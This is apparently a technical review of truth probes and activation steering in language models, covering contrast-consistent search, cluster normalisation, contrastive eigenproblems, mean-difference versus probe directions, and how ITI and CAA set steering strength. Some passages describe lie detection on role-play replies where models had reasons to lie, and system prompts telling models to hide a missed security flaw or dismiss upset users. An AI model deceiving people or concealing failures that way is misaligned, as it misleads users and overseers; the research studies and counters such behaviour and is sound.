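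Next they added to each prompt the opinion of a character called Alice, described as an expert whom everyone copied. Her opinion of each review was random. The methods predicted Alice's opinion but not whether the review was positive. As Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge, the probe may only have detected whether the word after "Alice thinks it is" matched the word at the end, rather than finding a representation of Alice's beliefs.

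A third experiment did not state Alice's opinion. The prompt explained that she always gave the wrong topic for texts about companies because she disliked capitalism, and then asked about a new text. Nearly half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer Alice would give for companies, but classified other topics well. PCA and k-means mostly gave the right answer.

Later tests found weaker effects. Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce the company result on any of three other models, where ordinary CCS remained accurate. On Mistral-7B, Alice's stated opinions lowered the average accuracy of CCS to 56%, but only a few probes followed her opinions. The random words were still a serious problem, lowering accuracy to 53%.

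CCS can detect "Banana" even though both texts in a pair contain the word. Laurito and colleagues suggest that this is because the model also represents combinations of features. Suppose that changing the final answer from "negative" to "positive" shifts the activation by d + u in prompts with "Banana" and by d − u in prompts with "Shed". The average shift is d, which CCS removes by subtracting the means. This leaves a shift of +u for every "Banana" pair and −u for every "Shed" pair. The two texts in each pair then lie on opposite sides along u, and the random word alone determines which text is on which side.

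### Removing distractions by clustering

To fix this, Laurito and colleagues propose cluster normalisation, which subtracts means within smaller groups. It averages the two activations in each pair. Since one text is true and the other false, truth should largely cancel out, while shared features such as "Banana" remain. An algorithm then groups pairs with similar averages, and CCS subtracts the means separately within each group. This removes d + u from the "Banana" group and d − u from the "Shed" group, so the distraction disappears from both.

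On Mistral-7B, the repair raised the accuracy of CCS from 53% to 77% with random words and from 56% to 77% with Alice's opinions. The accuracy of PCA rose from 51% to 81% with random words, but only from 68% to 69% with Alice's opinions. A supervised probe scored 94% with random words and 85% with Alice's opinions. The researchers clustered only the training data, so the gain doesn't depend on finding the same clusters in new examples.

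Clustering works only if the distraction forms groups that the algorithm can find. It does not help when the prompt's wording changes how the model represents truth. Laurito and colleagues tested Mistral-7B on statements from CommonClaim, a dataset that includes common misconceptions. CCS scored 66% with a plain prompt and 76% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful professor. Cluster normalisation changed neither figure by more than a percentage point. A supervised probe scored 81% with both prompts, so the relevant information was probably present in the activations each time but stood out less with the plain prompt.

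Better data cleaning may not solve the problem in the professor example. A language model learns to predict what many different people write, so it may represent what a professor, a conspiracy theorist or a party's voters would accept as true. Negating a claim also reverses each person's view of it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore expect future consistency-based methods to confuse the model's own knowledge with the beliefs of characters it can simulate. Burns has argued that a model would contain only a few truth-like features, so researchers could list them and pick out the right one. Farquhar and colleagues think there would be many, because representing the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people helps predict internet text.

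### What CCS actually optimises

In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) fitted CCS from 30 random starting points on each of nine datasets, using activations from the middle of Llama 2 7B. On the five datasets where CCS worked well, they also removed each of the two losses in turn. The table shows mean accuracy and standard deviation, in per cent, for activations at the answer token.

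| Dataset | CCS | Confidence loss only | Consistency loss only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 100 ± 0 | 100 ± 1 | 66 ± 11 |
| Spanish–English translation | 99 ± 0 | 96 ± 8 | 64 ± 13 |
| Cities | 99 ± 0 | 98 ± 4 | 70 ± 14 |
| Amazon reviews | 93 ± 0 | 94 ± 0 | 67 ± 9 |
| IMDb film reviews | 87 ± 0 | 81 ± 9 | 60 ± 6 |
| EntailmentBank | 79 ± 10 | | |
| SNLI | 71 ± 14 | | |
| COPA | 59 ± 6 | | |
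| RTE | 54 ± 6 | | |

The consistency loss expresses the idea behind CCS, but the method's accuracy depends mostly on the confidence loss. Burns and colleagues introduced the confidence loss to stop the probe from answering 0.5 to everything. If it did only that, another safeguard should be able to replace it. Schouten and Bloem tried fixing the length of w and removing directions along which the training activations don't vary, but accuracy with the consistency loss alone remained between 58% and 77%.

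Their explanation is that the confidence loss pulls the probe towards directions of high variance. The probe's output is confident only when w·φ̃ is far from zero. If the length of w is fixed, this requires a direction along which the activations differ a lot. On the film reviews, probes trained only for confidence had an average cosine similarity of more than 0.5 with the direction of greatest variance, while probes trained only for consistency had almost none of their length in the highest-variance directions.

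High variance helps because consistency is easy to achieve along a direction where activations barely vary. If every activation lies near zero along that direction, the probe outputs about 0.5 for both texts, and the outputs sum to about one whatever the question. Schouten and Bloem argue that relative consistency matters, meaning that the two positions should cancel each other out while each lies far from zero. The confidence loss encourages this, but it also draws the probe towards whatever varies most, even when truth varies less. This fits the experiments with random words.

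### Contrastive eigenproblems

Schouten and Bloem turn relative consistency into a calculation with an exact solution. For a direction w of length one, let aᵢ and bᵢ be the positions of the i-th pair's activations along w. If the two are perfectly consistent, their sum is zero. Subtracting the spread of the individual positions from the spread of the sums gives

Σ(aᵢ + bᵢ)² − Σ(aᵢ² + bᵢ²) = 2Σaᵢbᵢ

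and the best direction is the one that makes this as negative as possible. A pair at 3 and −3 contributes −18. A pair at 0.1 and −0.1 contributes only −0.02, although it is just as consistent in the original sense, and a pair at 3 and 3 contributes +18.

Let X⁺ and X⁻ be the tables of activations for the two sets, with one row for each text. The solution is the eigenvector of X⁺ᵀX⁻ + X⁻ᵀX⁺ with the most negative eigenvalue. It can be computed directly, so the result doesn't depend on a random starting point. This version still gives more weight to directions with a large spread. A second version divides by the spread instead of subtracting it, and the two performed about equally well. Both matched CCS where CCS was reliable and mostly fell between its worst and best runs elsewhere. Neither version separates directions that classify well from directions that steer well.

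The calculation also gives a full list of directions, ranked by how strongly the pairs contrast along each. A user can check without labels whether the first direction stands out clearly, as it should if the dataset isolates a single property. It did for the Amazon reviews, but the contrasts were much closer in strength for SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, and for the other datasets on which CCS was unreliable.

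On COPA, the top direction tracked sentiment rather than plausibility. Each COPA item describes an event and offers two possible causes or effects. For "The host served dinner to his guests", the options are that the guests were gracious and that they went hungry. Schouten and Bloem looked at the examples furthest apart along the top direction. "His guests went hungry" scored 3.2 and "His guests were gracious" scored −2.3. A scientist who "fabricated her data" scored 3.9 and one who "validated her theory" scored −2.9. Many of COPA's pairs contrast a pleasant option with an unpleasant one, and that contrast was stronger in the activations than the contrast between plausible and implausible options.

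The top direction predicted the right option barely better than chance. The second did so with 70% accuracy, slightly better than the best of the 30 CCS runs (68%). Llama 2 therefore seems to have represented the answer, but CCS usually found something else. Reading the extreme examples is enough to see that the top direction tracks sentiment, but confirming that the second tracks truth required labels.

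The same calculation can search for several properties at once. Schouten and Bloem wrote four versions of statements about cities, with the right or wrong country and with or without a negation. The first direction separated true statements from false ones, the second showed whether the statement would be true without its negation, and the third showed whether it contained a negation. This suggests one reason why probes trained on unnegated statements fail on negated ones. The first two properties always agree in unnegated statements, so a probe trained on them could learn either one, but the two always disagree when the statement is negated.

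### Harder tests for label-free methods

Methods like CCS would be most useful for questions whose answers people don't know, so their failures would be hard to notice. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, argue that the usual tests are too easy because their datasets are balanced, contain no feature more prominent than truth and include only questions that have an answer.

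Canavan and colleagues also tested newer methods that do not look for a direction. Internal Coherence Maximization, from 2025, labels a whole set of statements true or false, searching for labels that don't contradict one another and that the model can predict from the other labels. They report that fine-tuning a model on these labels worked as well as fine-tuning it on correct ones when the training set was small. They tested a related method that needs less compute, bootstrapped few-shot prompting, which uses the model's labels from one round as examples in the next round's prompt. It reportedly produces labels of similar accuracy. The objection to CCS also applies to these methods, because what most people believe could be consistent and predictable too.

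In the first challenge, Llama 3.1 8B had to choose the correct one of two solutions to a school maths problem. As a distraction, the prompt mentioned that a professor favoured one solution, which was picked at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Adding extra punctuation to one solution usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its tense by less than 2. Cluster normalisation did not appreciably improve CCS or PCA on the professor test.

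They then used real political statements, each with one label for accuracy and another for political leaning. When the prompt was about leaning, the answers from every method matched the leaning labels better than the accuracy labels. When the prompt was about whether the statement was factually correct, this was still true of every method except one that combined many PCA directions.

The second challenge mixed maths solutions with political value judgements that have no correct answer, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method should be confident about the maths and unsure about the politics. Canavan and colleagues measured what share of the variation in scores came from the maths solutions, where 50% would mean that a method scored both kinds of claim in the same way. No label-free method reached 60%, even though some distinguished right from wrong maths solutions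 well, with an AUROC above 0.8. CCS's scores partly separated the maths claims from the political ones.

The third challenge was label imbalance. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* had already pointed out that Burns and colleagues used only balanced data, and showed that CCS can fail on imbalanced data. This can happen because CCS subtracts each set's mean from the "Yes" and "No" activations. Suppose truth shifts an activation by +t and falsehood by −t, and "Yes" is right for 99% of the questions. The mean of the "Yes" set then contains 0.98t, so subtracting it leaves 0.02t in a correct "Yes" and −1.98t in an incorrect one. Almost no information about truth remains in 99% of the pairs, and none remains if "Yes" is always right.

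The results only partly fit this explanation. CCS and PCA did much worse than on balanced data when every maths solution in the training set was correct, as expected. But they did as well or better when every solution was incorrect, although the subtraction should remove just as much in that case. Canavan and colleagues call this surprising and do not explain it.

They also tested imbalance on a task where it would be common in practice, telling harmless sequences of computer commands from malicious ones. When at least 99% of the training sequences were harmless, no method that learned from them had an AUROC above 0.75. A probe trained with labels on a much easier task, judging which of two numbers is larger, was unaffected by the imbalance because it was not trained on these sequences. It reached 0.87 on Llama 3.1 70B, but only 0.67 on the 8B model.

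## Computing a direction from labelled examples

Labels remove the main uncertainty of CCS because the researcher decides which texts count as true, rather than relying on truth being the property that reverses most clearly between a statement and its negation. The researcher must still choose how to turn the two labelled groups of activations into one direction, usually by taking either the weights of a logistic probe or the difference between the group averages. These methods can give quite different directions on the same data.

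### Probe weights and mean difference

A logistic probe has the same form as a linear CCS probe, p = σ(w·x + b), but learns w and b from labels by minimising

−Σ[yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)]

where yᵢ is 1 for a true text and 0 for a false one. The weight vector w is a natural candidate for steering, since moving x along w is the quickest way to raise p.

The mean difference requires no training:

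d = μ⁺ − μ⁻

Here μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the average activations on true and on false texts, not on "Yes" and "No" texts as in CCS. ITI and CAA both use the mean difference, though they take it from different places:

ITI: θ(l, h) = (1/n⁺) Σ x(l, h) over true answers − (1/n⁻) Σ x(l, h) over false answers

CAA: v(L) = (1/n) Σ [a_L(qᵢ, cᵢ⁺) − a_L(qᵢ, cᵢ⁻)]

Here x(l, h) is the output of head h in layer l, and a_L(q, c) is the residual stream at layer L on the answer letter c, given question q. The letter c⁺ stands for the option that shows the behaviour, and c⁻ stands for the other option.

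An average of differences equals a difference of averages, so the two formulas do the same arithmetic, and shuffling CAA's pairs would not change the vector. But pairing ensures that each question appears equally often in both averages, so anything that depends only on the question cancels exactly. In ITI, a question with two true answers and six false ones counts more in one average than in the other, so part of its topic can remain in the direction.

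Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, uses a third method, similar to the PCA method that Burns and colleagues tried. It finds the direction w that maximises Σ(w·δᵢ)², where δᵢ is the difference within the i-th true/false pair. Swapping the two texts in a pair reverses δᵢ but leaves the square unchanged, so this method needs labels only to decide which end of the final direction means "true". The mean difference needs a label for every pair, but it averages out effects that point one way in some pairs and the opposite way in others. The random words "Banana" and "Shed", which misled CCS through such an effect, would cancel out of a mean difference as long as each word appeared equally often with each right answer.

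### Why the best classifier can be a poor vector to add

Suppose activations had only two dimensions, with true texts centred on (1, 0) and false ones on (−1, 0). Within each group, the variance along each axis is 1 and the covariance between the axes is 0.8, so the points form two long clouds that slope up to the right. A feature unrelated to truth, such as topic, could cause this slope by raising or lowering both coordinates together.

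The mean difference is (2, 0). If both groups have a normal distribution with the same covariance matrix C, the best linear classifier points along C⁻¹d. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, prove that logistic regression finds this direction given unlimited data. In the example,

C⁻¹d = (2, −1.6)/0.36 ≈ (5.56, −4.44)

which is (0.78, −0.62) when scaled to length one, about 39 degrees away from the mean difference.

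The classifier uses the second coordinate, even though its average is zero in both groups, because it carries information about the noise in the first. If a text's second coordinate is unusually high, its first is probably too high as well, by 0.8 times as much. Subtracting this error gives the corrected score x₁ − 0.8x₂, which has a standard deviation of 0.6 instead of 1 and raises accuracy from 84% to 95%.

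This correction is harmless when the vector is only used to read activations, but adding the vector to them changes them. Moving a false text along the classifier's direction by 2 units on the first axis also moves it −1.6 units on the second, so the average false text ends up at (1, −1.6) instead of (1, 0). Allowing for the shape of the cloud, only about 3% of true texts lie that far from their centre. This point would still score as truer than the average true text on the probe, with a corrected score of 2.28 compared with 1. Adding the mean difference instead moves the cloud of false texts exactly onto the cloud of true ones.

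Multiplying by C⁻¹ divides each component of d by the variance in that direction, which favours directions where activations barely vary. In the example, the variance is 1.8 along the length of the cloud and 0.2 across it, so the classifier weights the narrow direction nine times as heavily as the long one. The mismatch can be larger in real activations, which have thousands of dimensions, some with far less variance. A large shift along those dimensions could produce activations unlike any the model normally computes.

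Schouten and Bloem make the same distinction between the direction that separates two groups and the direction in which a text must move to become its opposite. In their idealised case, the two directions are the same when the other features are at right angles to the property of interest. Otherwise, a probe trained to classify will generally not find the second direction.

The mean difference, d, also includes any confound in the examples. Marks and Tegmark use d as their truth direction and apply the C⁻¹ correction only to classify new examples of the same kind.

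### Comparing directions on TruthfulQA

The table gives fuller results for the LLaMA-7B comparison above, in which Li and colleagues applied each direction at its own best strength. The last column gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much steering changed the model's next-token probabilities on ordinary web text. Zero means no change.

| Direction | Strength (α) | True*informative (%) | True (%) | KL divergence |
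|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30.5 | 31.6 | 0 |
| Random | 20 | 31.2 | 32.3 | 0.02 |
| CCS | 5 | 33.4 | 34.7 | 0.06 |
| Probe weights | 15 | 34.8 | 36.3 | 0.06 |
| Mean difference | 20 | 42.3 | 45.1 | 0.27 |

The mean difference raised the combined score by 11.8 points and the probe weights raised it by 4.3. The strengths were tuned, so the probe's lower score can't be explained by too weak a push. But the mean difference also disturbed the model's ordinary predictions more than four times as much as the probe weights did. The random direction changed almost nothing at the same strength, so the size of the push is not enough by itself to raise the score.

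The combined scores for the mean difference and the probe weights differ by 7.5 percentage points, but the size of this gap is uncertain. Over five runs, the standard deviation of the score appears to be about 5 points for the mean difference and 1 point for the probe weights. The model is also old and was small even in 2023.

The comparison is a poor test of CCS in particular. Li and colleagues used labels to build each pair, sampling one true and one false answer to the same question, and to fix the sign of each CCS direction. The two answers can differ in many words, while the pairs usually used for CCS differ in only one, so a direction computed from the usual pairs might steer better.

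### Making a model treat false statements as true

Marks and Tegmark ran a more controlled test on Llama 2, with simple statements such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam". They first looked for where the model stores information about whether a statement is true. The prompt listed some statements labelled TRUE or FALSE and ended with an unlabelled one, such as "The city of Chicago is in Canada". They replaced single activations with those from a run with "Toronto" instead of "Chicago", and measured how much each replacement moved the model's output towards TRUE. The activations that mattered were at the city name, at the end of the statement and its full stop, and at the very end of the prompt. Those at the end of the statement and its full stop come after the whole statement, so they could plausibly hold information about its truth.

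They then computed directions from statements about cities or comparisons between numbers, and applied them to statements about Spanish words, such as "The Spanish word 'fruta' means 'goat'". They added the direction at the end of each false statement, or subtracted it at the end of each true one, and recorded P(TRUE) − P(FALSE). They scaled the change in this difference so that 0 means no effect and 1 means the model labelled false statements TRUE as confidently as it normally labels true ones, or true statements FALSE as confidently as it normally labels false ones.

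The table gives the scores for the two sets of examples used to test all three methods. One consists of statements about cities and their negations, and the other of number comparisons using both "larger than" and "smaller than".

| Examples | Direction | 13B: false to true | 13B: true to false | 70B: false to true | 70B: true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Mean difference | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
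| Cities | Probe weights | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities | CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Numbers | Mean difference | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Numbers | Probe weights | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| Numbers | CCS | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.57 | 1.02 |

The mean difference had the largest effect in 14 of 16 comparisons, counting two further sets, one containing only unnegated city statements and the other only "larger than" statements. All three kinds of probe classified the Spanish statements about equally well, so a probe's accuracy did not predict the size of its effect. The mean difference's advantage was much larger in the 13-billion-parameter model than in the 70-billion-parameter one, where every method could make the model reject true statements almost completely.

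The mean difference's advantage may come partly from a longer push. Marks and Tegmark scaled each direction so that adding it raised the average false statement's score, on that direction's own probe, to the average true statement's score. This gives the full vector d for the mean difference and the projection of d, which is shorter, for any other direction. In the two-dimensional example, the classifier's push would be (1.22, −0.98), which covers only 61% of the distance along the first axis. Length can't explain all of the advantage, because the mean difference also did better on TruthfulQA, where each direction was used at its own best strength.

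The evidence that the vectors act on truth alone is weaker. As a control, Marks and Tegmark computed a mean difference between likely and unlikely final words in text that was not a set of factual claims. In the 13B model, this vector scored 0.70 for false to true and 0.54 for true to false, although the corresponding probe was poor at telling true statements from false ones. Truth and probability are strongly correlated (0.95) in the Spanish statements, so a vector that made a statement seem more plausible could be mistaken for a truth vector. The city vector did better than this control, and its examples included negated statements, in which the false version is usually more probable. For example, "The city of Paris is not in France" is false, but "France" is the most likely country to follow "Paris is not in". Together, these suggest an effect beyond plausibility. A stronger test would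 also have steered the model on negated Spanish statements.

Adding opposite examples did not always help. In the 13B model, the mean difference scored 0.71 and 0.79 with "larger than" comparisons alone. Adding "smaller than" comparisons lowered these scores to 0.26 and 0.53, even though it made the probes more accurate on Spanish. Marks and Tegmark call the result surprising and do not explain it.

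### Truth in more than one dimension

A second probe at right angles to the first can beat chance even when true and false statements differ on average along only one axis. In the two-dimensional example, the first classifier doesn't point along that axis, so removing its direction leaves some of the difference behind, and a second classifier at right angles to it is still right 68% of the time. Li and colleagues' second probe also beat chance, but this doesn't establish their conclusion that truth occupies a subspace rather than a single direction.

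Marks and Tegmark cite a theorem by Belrose and co-workers, which shows that if two groups have the same average activation, no linear probe can achieve a lower loss than one that ignores the activations. Removing the mean difference between true and false texts therefore leaves nothing a linear probe can use to tell them apart. One set of true and false texts has only one mean difference, so it is more useful to ask whether different kinds of statement share it.

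Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, found that affirmative and negated statements do not. They collected statements on six topics, negated each one, and described the activations at the final full stop as

a ≈ μᵢ + τ·t_G + τp·t_P

where μᵢ is the average for the i-th set of statements, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction t_G points from false to true in both kinds of statement. The polarity-sensitive direction t_P points from false to true in affirmative statements and from true to false in negated ones.

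Under the formula, the mean difference is 2(t_G + t_P) for affirmative statements and 2(t_G − t_P) for negated ones. If t_G and t_P are at right angles and equally long, the two mean differences are also at right angles, and a direction computed from affirmative statements does not separate true negated statements from false ones. If t_G and t_P are at right angles but t_P is longer, the direction ranks false negated statements above true ones, which could explain Levinstein and Herrmann's result. Averaging the two mean differences cancels t_P and leaves 2t_G, so a balanced set of affirmative and negated examples corrects the problem.

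In Llama 3 8B, two directions accounted for more than 60% of the truth-related variation between the group averages, and they roughly matched t_G and t_P. Adding statements joined by "and" or "or" did not produce a third major direction. But after Bürger and colleagues removed both directions, true and false statements about cities could still be told apart, which suggests that some truth-related features are topic-specific.

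*Truth is Universal* also builds a classifier from t_G and a direction for whether a statement contains a negation. On new topics, the classifier scored 93.9%, about the same as a logistic probe trained on the same statements (94.5%), while CCS scored 82.3%. The classifier did better than both on 104 replies that the model wrote in role-play scenarios, some of which included a reason to lie, such as an estate agent having to sell a termite-infested house. It told lies from truthful replies with 95% accuracy, compared with 79% for the logistic probe and 73% for CCS. The paper's conference slides put the classifier's accuracy at 93.8%.

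The same method works on Qwen3-32B, a newer and larger model. *Social Priors* (2026) computed t_G from statements about cities and Spanish words, and this direction perfectly separated true from false among both affirmative and negated statements. On other statements, in 15 models including fine-tuned versions of Qwen, its AUROC ranged from 0.94 to 1.00.

The two dimensions may be a stage in the computation rather than a fixed feature of how models represent truth. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) measured both directions in every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. At layer 7, t_P explained about 38% of the truth-related variation and t_G about 10%. At layer 12, the layer that Bürger and colleagues studied in Llama 3 8B, each explained about 33%, and in the middle layers t_G explained more than t_P. Between layers 4 and 10, a probe trained on affirmative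 city statements classified them almost perfectly but ranked their negations almost perfectly backwards. Marks and Tegmark saw a similar progression across the layers of Llama 2 13B, where the mean differences for city statements and their negations were opposite at first, then at right angles, and finally aligned.

This is a reason to include negated examples and avoid early layers when computing a steering direction. The only direct evidence comes from the Llama 2 experiments, in which adding negated city statements raised the false-to-true score of the mean difference from 0.77 to 0.85 in the 13B model and from 0.58 to 0.81 in the 70B model.

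### How context changes the direction

A statement's position along a truth direction also depends on the text before it. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) gave models premises followed by a conclusion that they supported or contradicted. In one example, the premises are that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December is in its winter, and the conclusion is about which month has the shortest days. In Llama 2 7B, a mean-difference probe trained without premises gave conclusions an average probability of being true of about 0.49 on their own, 0.71 after supporting premises and 0.31 after contradicting ones.

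Some of this sensitivity is reasonable, since evidence should change a verdict, but the probes also responded strongly to irrelevant text. Random characters in place of the premises shifted the mean-difference probe about 0.7 times as much as the real premises did, and unrelated sentences shifted it 0.8 times as much. For a logistic probe, the figures were 1.0 and 0.9. Training the probes on examples that included premises reduced all four ratios to between 0.5 and 0.6.

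Schouten and colleagues also shifted Llama 2 13B's representations of the premises along each direction. Making a premise "less true" lowered the probability of conclusions it supported, by up to about ten percentage points, and raised the probability of conclusions it contradicted. Every shift had the same length, and the probe weights again had a smaller effect than the mean difference, which answers the objection about length in the earlier experiment. However, these probabilities were the probe's scores for the conclusions, not measurements of what the model wrote.

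Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) offer a possible reason for the dependence on context in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*. They trained a one-layer transformer on data in which true statements tended to appear with other true statements, and false ones with other false ones. The model first memorised individual facts, then learned to separate true from false along a line, which helped it predict the text that followed. If large models learn truth for the same reason, earlier sentences should affect how they represent later ones.

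The direction also depends on whether the training statements follow an instruction. Poulis and colleagues compared probes trained on bare statements with probes trained on the same statements after the question "Is the following correct?" For simple facts, the two directions were almost at right angles, whereas probes trained with differently worded instructions gave very similar directions. ITI computes its directions from questions and answers alone but applies them after a prompt that tells the model to avoid common myths. It still raised truthfulness despite this mismatch, but directions computed under the prompt in use might work better.

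A direction computed from simple facts may also fail on claims that take several steps to check. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on statements about whether exactly two of two listed cities are in a given country, which a model can check without counting. The probe's AUROC on lists of five cities was 0.57, barely above chance. A probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82, so the activations did contain the information, but along a different direction. Similarly, probes trained on arithmetic with two operations scored below 0.65 on arithmetic with three. The models had 2 to 9 billion parameters, and larger ones may represent such claims more uniformly.

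## Where, when and how strongly to add the vector, and what it costs

Steering with a direction requires choosing where in the network to add it, at which tokens and how strongly. Both ITI and CAA set the strength by trial and error, and finding good settings usually takes far more computation than the steering itself.

### ITI: a large push on a few heads

Li and colleagues train a separate linear probe on each of LLaMA-7B's 1,024 attention heads, 32 in each of 32 layers. They fit each probe to four fifths of the labelled answers and rank the heads by their probes' accuracy on the remaining fifth. Many probes do no better than chance. The best, on the 18th head in layer 14, reaches 83.3% accuracy.

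ITI keeps the K highest-ranked heads and changes the attention step in their layers to

x(l+1) = x(l) + Σ Q(l, h)·[o(l, h) + α·σ(l, h)·θ(l, h)]

Here o(l, h) is the output of head h in layer l, and Q(l, h) is the matrix that projects it back to the full width of the residual stream. The vector θ(l, h) is the mean difference, scaled to length one, and σ(l, h) is the standard deviation of the head's outputs along it. For heads that are not steered, θ is zero. The model repeats this addition for each token it generates.

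Li and colleagues tried various combinations of K and α and settled on K = 48, which is fewer than 5% of the heads, and α = 15. They had no theoretical argument for either value.

An α of 15 is a very large shift. If a head's outputs are roughly normally distributed, a probe accuracy of 83.3% means that the averages for true and false answers are at most about 1.4 standard deviations apart. ITI therefore moves even the best head more than ten times the distance between the two averages. In the two-dimensional example above, adding the mean difference once was enough to move the false texts onto the true ones. ITI may need a larger shift because 48 heads contribute only a small part of the residual stream.

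As the strength α increases, the combined TruthfulQA score rises and then falls. The model replies "I have no comment" more and more often, which eventually lowers the score more than the added truthfulness raises it. Li and colleagues advise users to set α by trial and error, choosing a higher value if a false answer would be worse than an unhelpful one.

They also compared head selection with two alternatives, each at its own best strength. The first steers every head. The second trains a single probe on the outputs of all heads together and steers only the coordinates (individual numbers in those outputs) with the largest weights, using as many coordinates as the selected heads contain. The informative share in the table is the combined score divided by the share of true answers.

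| What ITI steers | α | True*informative (%) | True (%) | Informative (%) | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All heads | 5 | 35.4 | 37.1 | 95 | 0.08 |
| Selected coordinates | 15 | 39.2 | 55.3 | 71 | 1.95 |
| Selected heads | 20 | 42.3 | 45.1 | 94 | 0.27 |

Steering selected coordinates produced the most true answers, but many were uninformative, and it disturbed the model's predictions on ordinary text seven times as much as steering selected heads. With all heads, the best strength was only 5, which limited how much the answers could improve. The single probe was slightly more accurate than the best head's probe (84.4%), so here too better classification did not lead to better steering.

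### CAA: one layer, after the prompt

To choose the layer, Panickssery and colleagues added the vector at each layer in turn, with multipliers of 1 and −1, and measured how far the model's answers to 50 held-out questions shifted. The effect peaked at similar layers for all seven behaviours, around layer 13 in Llama 2 7B Chat and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the 13B model. They used the same questions to choose the layer and to report the effect, which could exaggerate it slightly, but the agreement between behaviours makes a chance result unlikely.

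Panickssery and colleagues found that a vector computed at layer 13 also worked when they added it at other layers, and worked even better at some earlier ones. The effect dropped steeply around layer 17. They suggest that by then the model has already used the relevant information, so changing it comes too late. A good layer therefore has to be late enough for the model to represent the behaviour and early enough for the remaining layers to act on it. One layer may not suit every input, and *Where to Steer* (2026) proposes choosing the layer separately for each input.

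Once they had chosen a layer, Panickssery and colleagues added the vector at every position after the prompt and tried a range of multipliers. Larger multipliers made the writing worse, according to both GPT-4 and human readers, so the researchers limited the range to keep the text readable.

### What a multiplier measures

The same multiplier can produce different steering strengths for different behaviours and layers. CAA vectors for different behaviours have different lengths (norms), so Panickssery and colleagues rescale them to a common length. They don't rescale across layers, because the residual stream generally grows exponentially in length as it passes through the network. They used one multiplier for the whole layer search, which they acknowledge could have favoured some layers, since each layer may have its own best strength.

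How strongly a steering vector acts depends on its length relative to the activation's. Before each attention step and each multilayer perceptron, the model rescales the residual stream to a standard length, so these parts respond mainly to its direction. For example, adding a vector of length 10 at right angles to the activation turns an activation of length 20 by about 27 degrees, but one of length 100 by less than 6 degrees.

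Xenos and colleagues therefore express strength as a fraction of each activation's own length:

h′ = h + α·‖h‖·v̂

where ‖h‖ is the length of the activation h, and v̂ is the steering vector scaled to length one. An α of 0.2 then adds a push one fifth as long as the activation, in any layer of any model. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) uses the same rule to compare models of different sizes, because larger models tend to have longer activations. Published multipliers are usually in raw units, so a multiplier of 2 in one study and 5 in another does not tell a reader which push was stronger.

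*Angular Steering* (2025) rotates the activation by a chosen angle, leaving its length unchanged. According to *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026), adjusting what CAA adds to each token's activation and then restoring the activation's original length gives exactly the same result as one of the rotation methods.

Relative strength doesn't remove every difference between layers. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained steering vectors for mathematical reasoning in Qwen2.5-Math-7B and found that the vectors at layers 23 and 24 did worse than those at neighbouring layers. Inserting the layer 24 vector just after the next layer's rescaling step, instead of before it, removed most of the gap.

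### Why more strength stops helping

Part of the inverted U may come from how models turn scores into probabilities. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, analyse a simplified model in which the steered activation directly determines the next token. In this model, steering changes a token's probability to

p(z; α) ∝ p(z)·exp(α·M(z))

where p(z) is the probability of token z without steering. M(z) measures how much more likely the token is after the positive examples than after the negative ones, on a logarithmic scale. The symbol ∝ means that the model rescales the results to add up to one.

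A token becomes more likely as long as its M is above the current average, in which likelier tokens count for more. Steering keeps raising this average, so it eventually overtakes every token except those with the highest M. Suppose that there are only three possible tokens, with M values of 0, 1 and 2:

| Strength (α) | M = 0 | M = 1 | M = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89% | 10% | 1% |
| 1 | 72% | 22% | 6% |
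| 2 | 41% | 34% | 25% |
| 3 | 13% | 29% | 58% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 6% | 93% |

The middle token peaks at about 35%, near α = 2.2, and then declines. At α = 5 the model almost always picks the same token, which in a real model would produce repetitive text. The useful range lies in between, where the target tokens have become more likely but others still have a chance of being picked. The peak depends on the starting probabilities, so the best strength differs from prompt to prompt.

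Taimeskhanov and colleagues found support for their predictions in eleven language models. Their theory treats a concept as a fixed set of tokens. This probably suits style better than truth, because casual writing has a typical vocabulary, while a word like "Paris" is right in some answers and wrong in others.

### Which tokens to steer

CAA does not add the vector at the prompt tokens, which can make steering much less effective if the prompt causes the problem. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) gave models system prompts that told them to hide a failure, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, or to be dismissive towards upset users. They added a fixed vector for honesty or compassion, either at the generated tokens only or at all tokens, including the prompt. Another language model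 scored the replies from 0 to 100.

| Model and trait | No steering | Generated tokens only | All tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, honesty | 24 | 38 | 75 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, compassion | 25 | 62 | 78 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, honesty | 31 | 45 | 80 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, compassion | 20 | 60 | 71 |

Their explanation is that steering the prompt tokens weakens the harmful instruction before the model starts to reply. The advantage could be smaller for a model that misbehaves without such an instruction.

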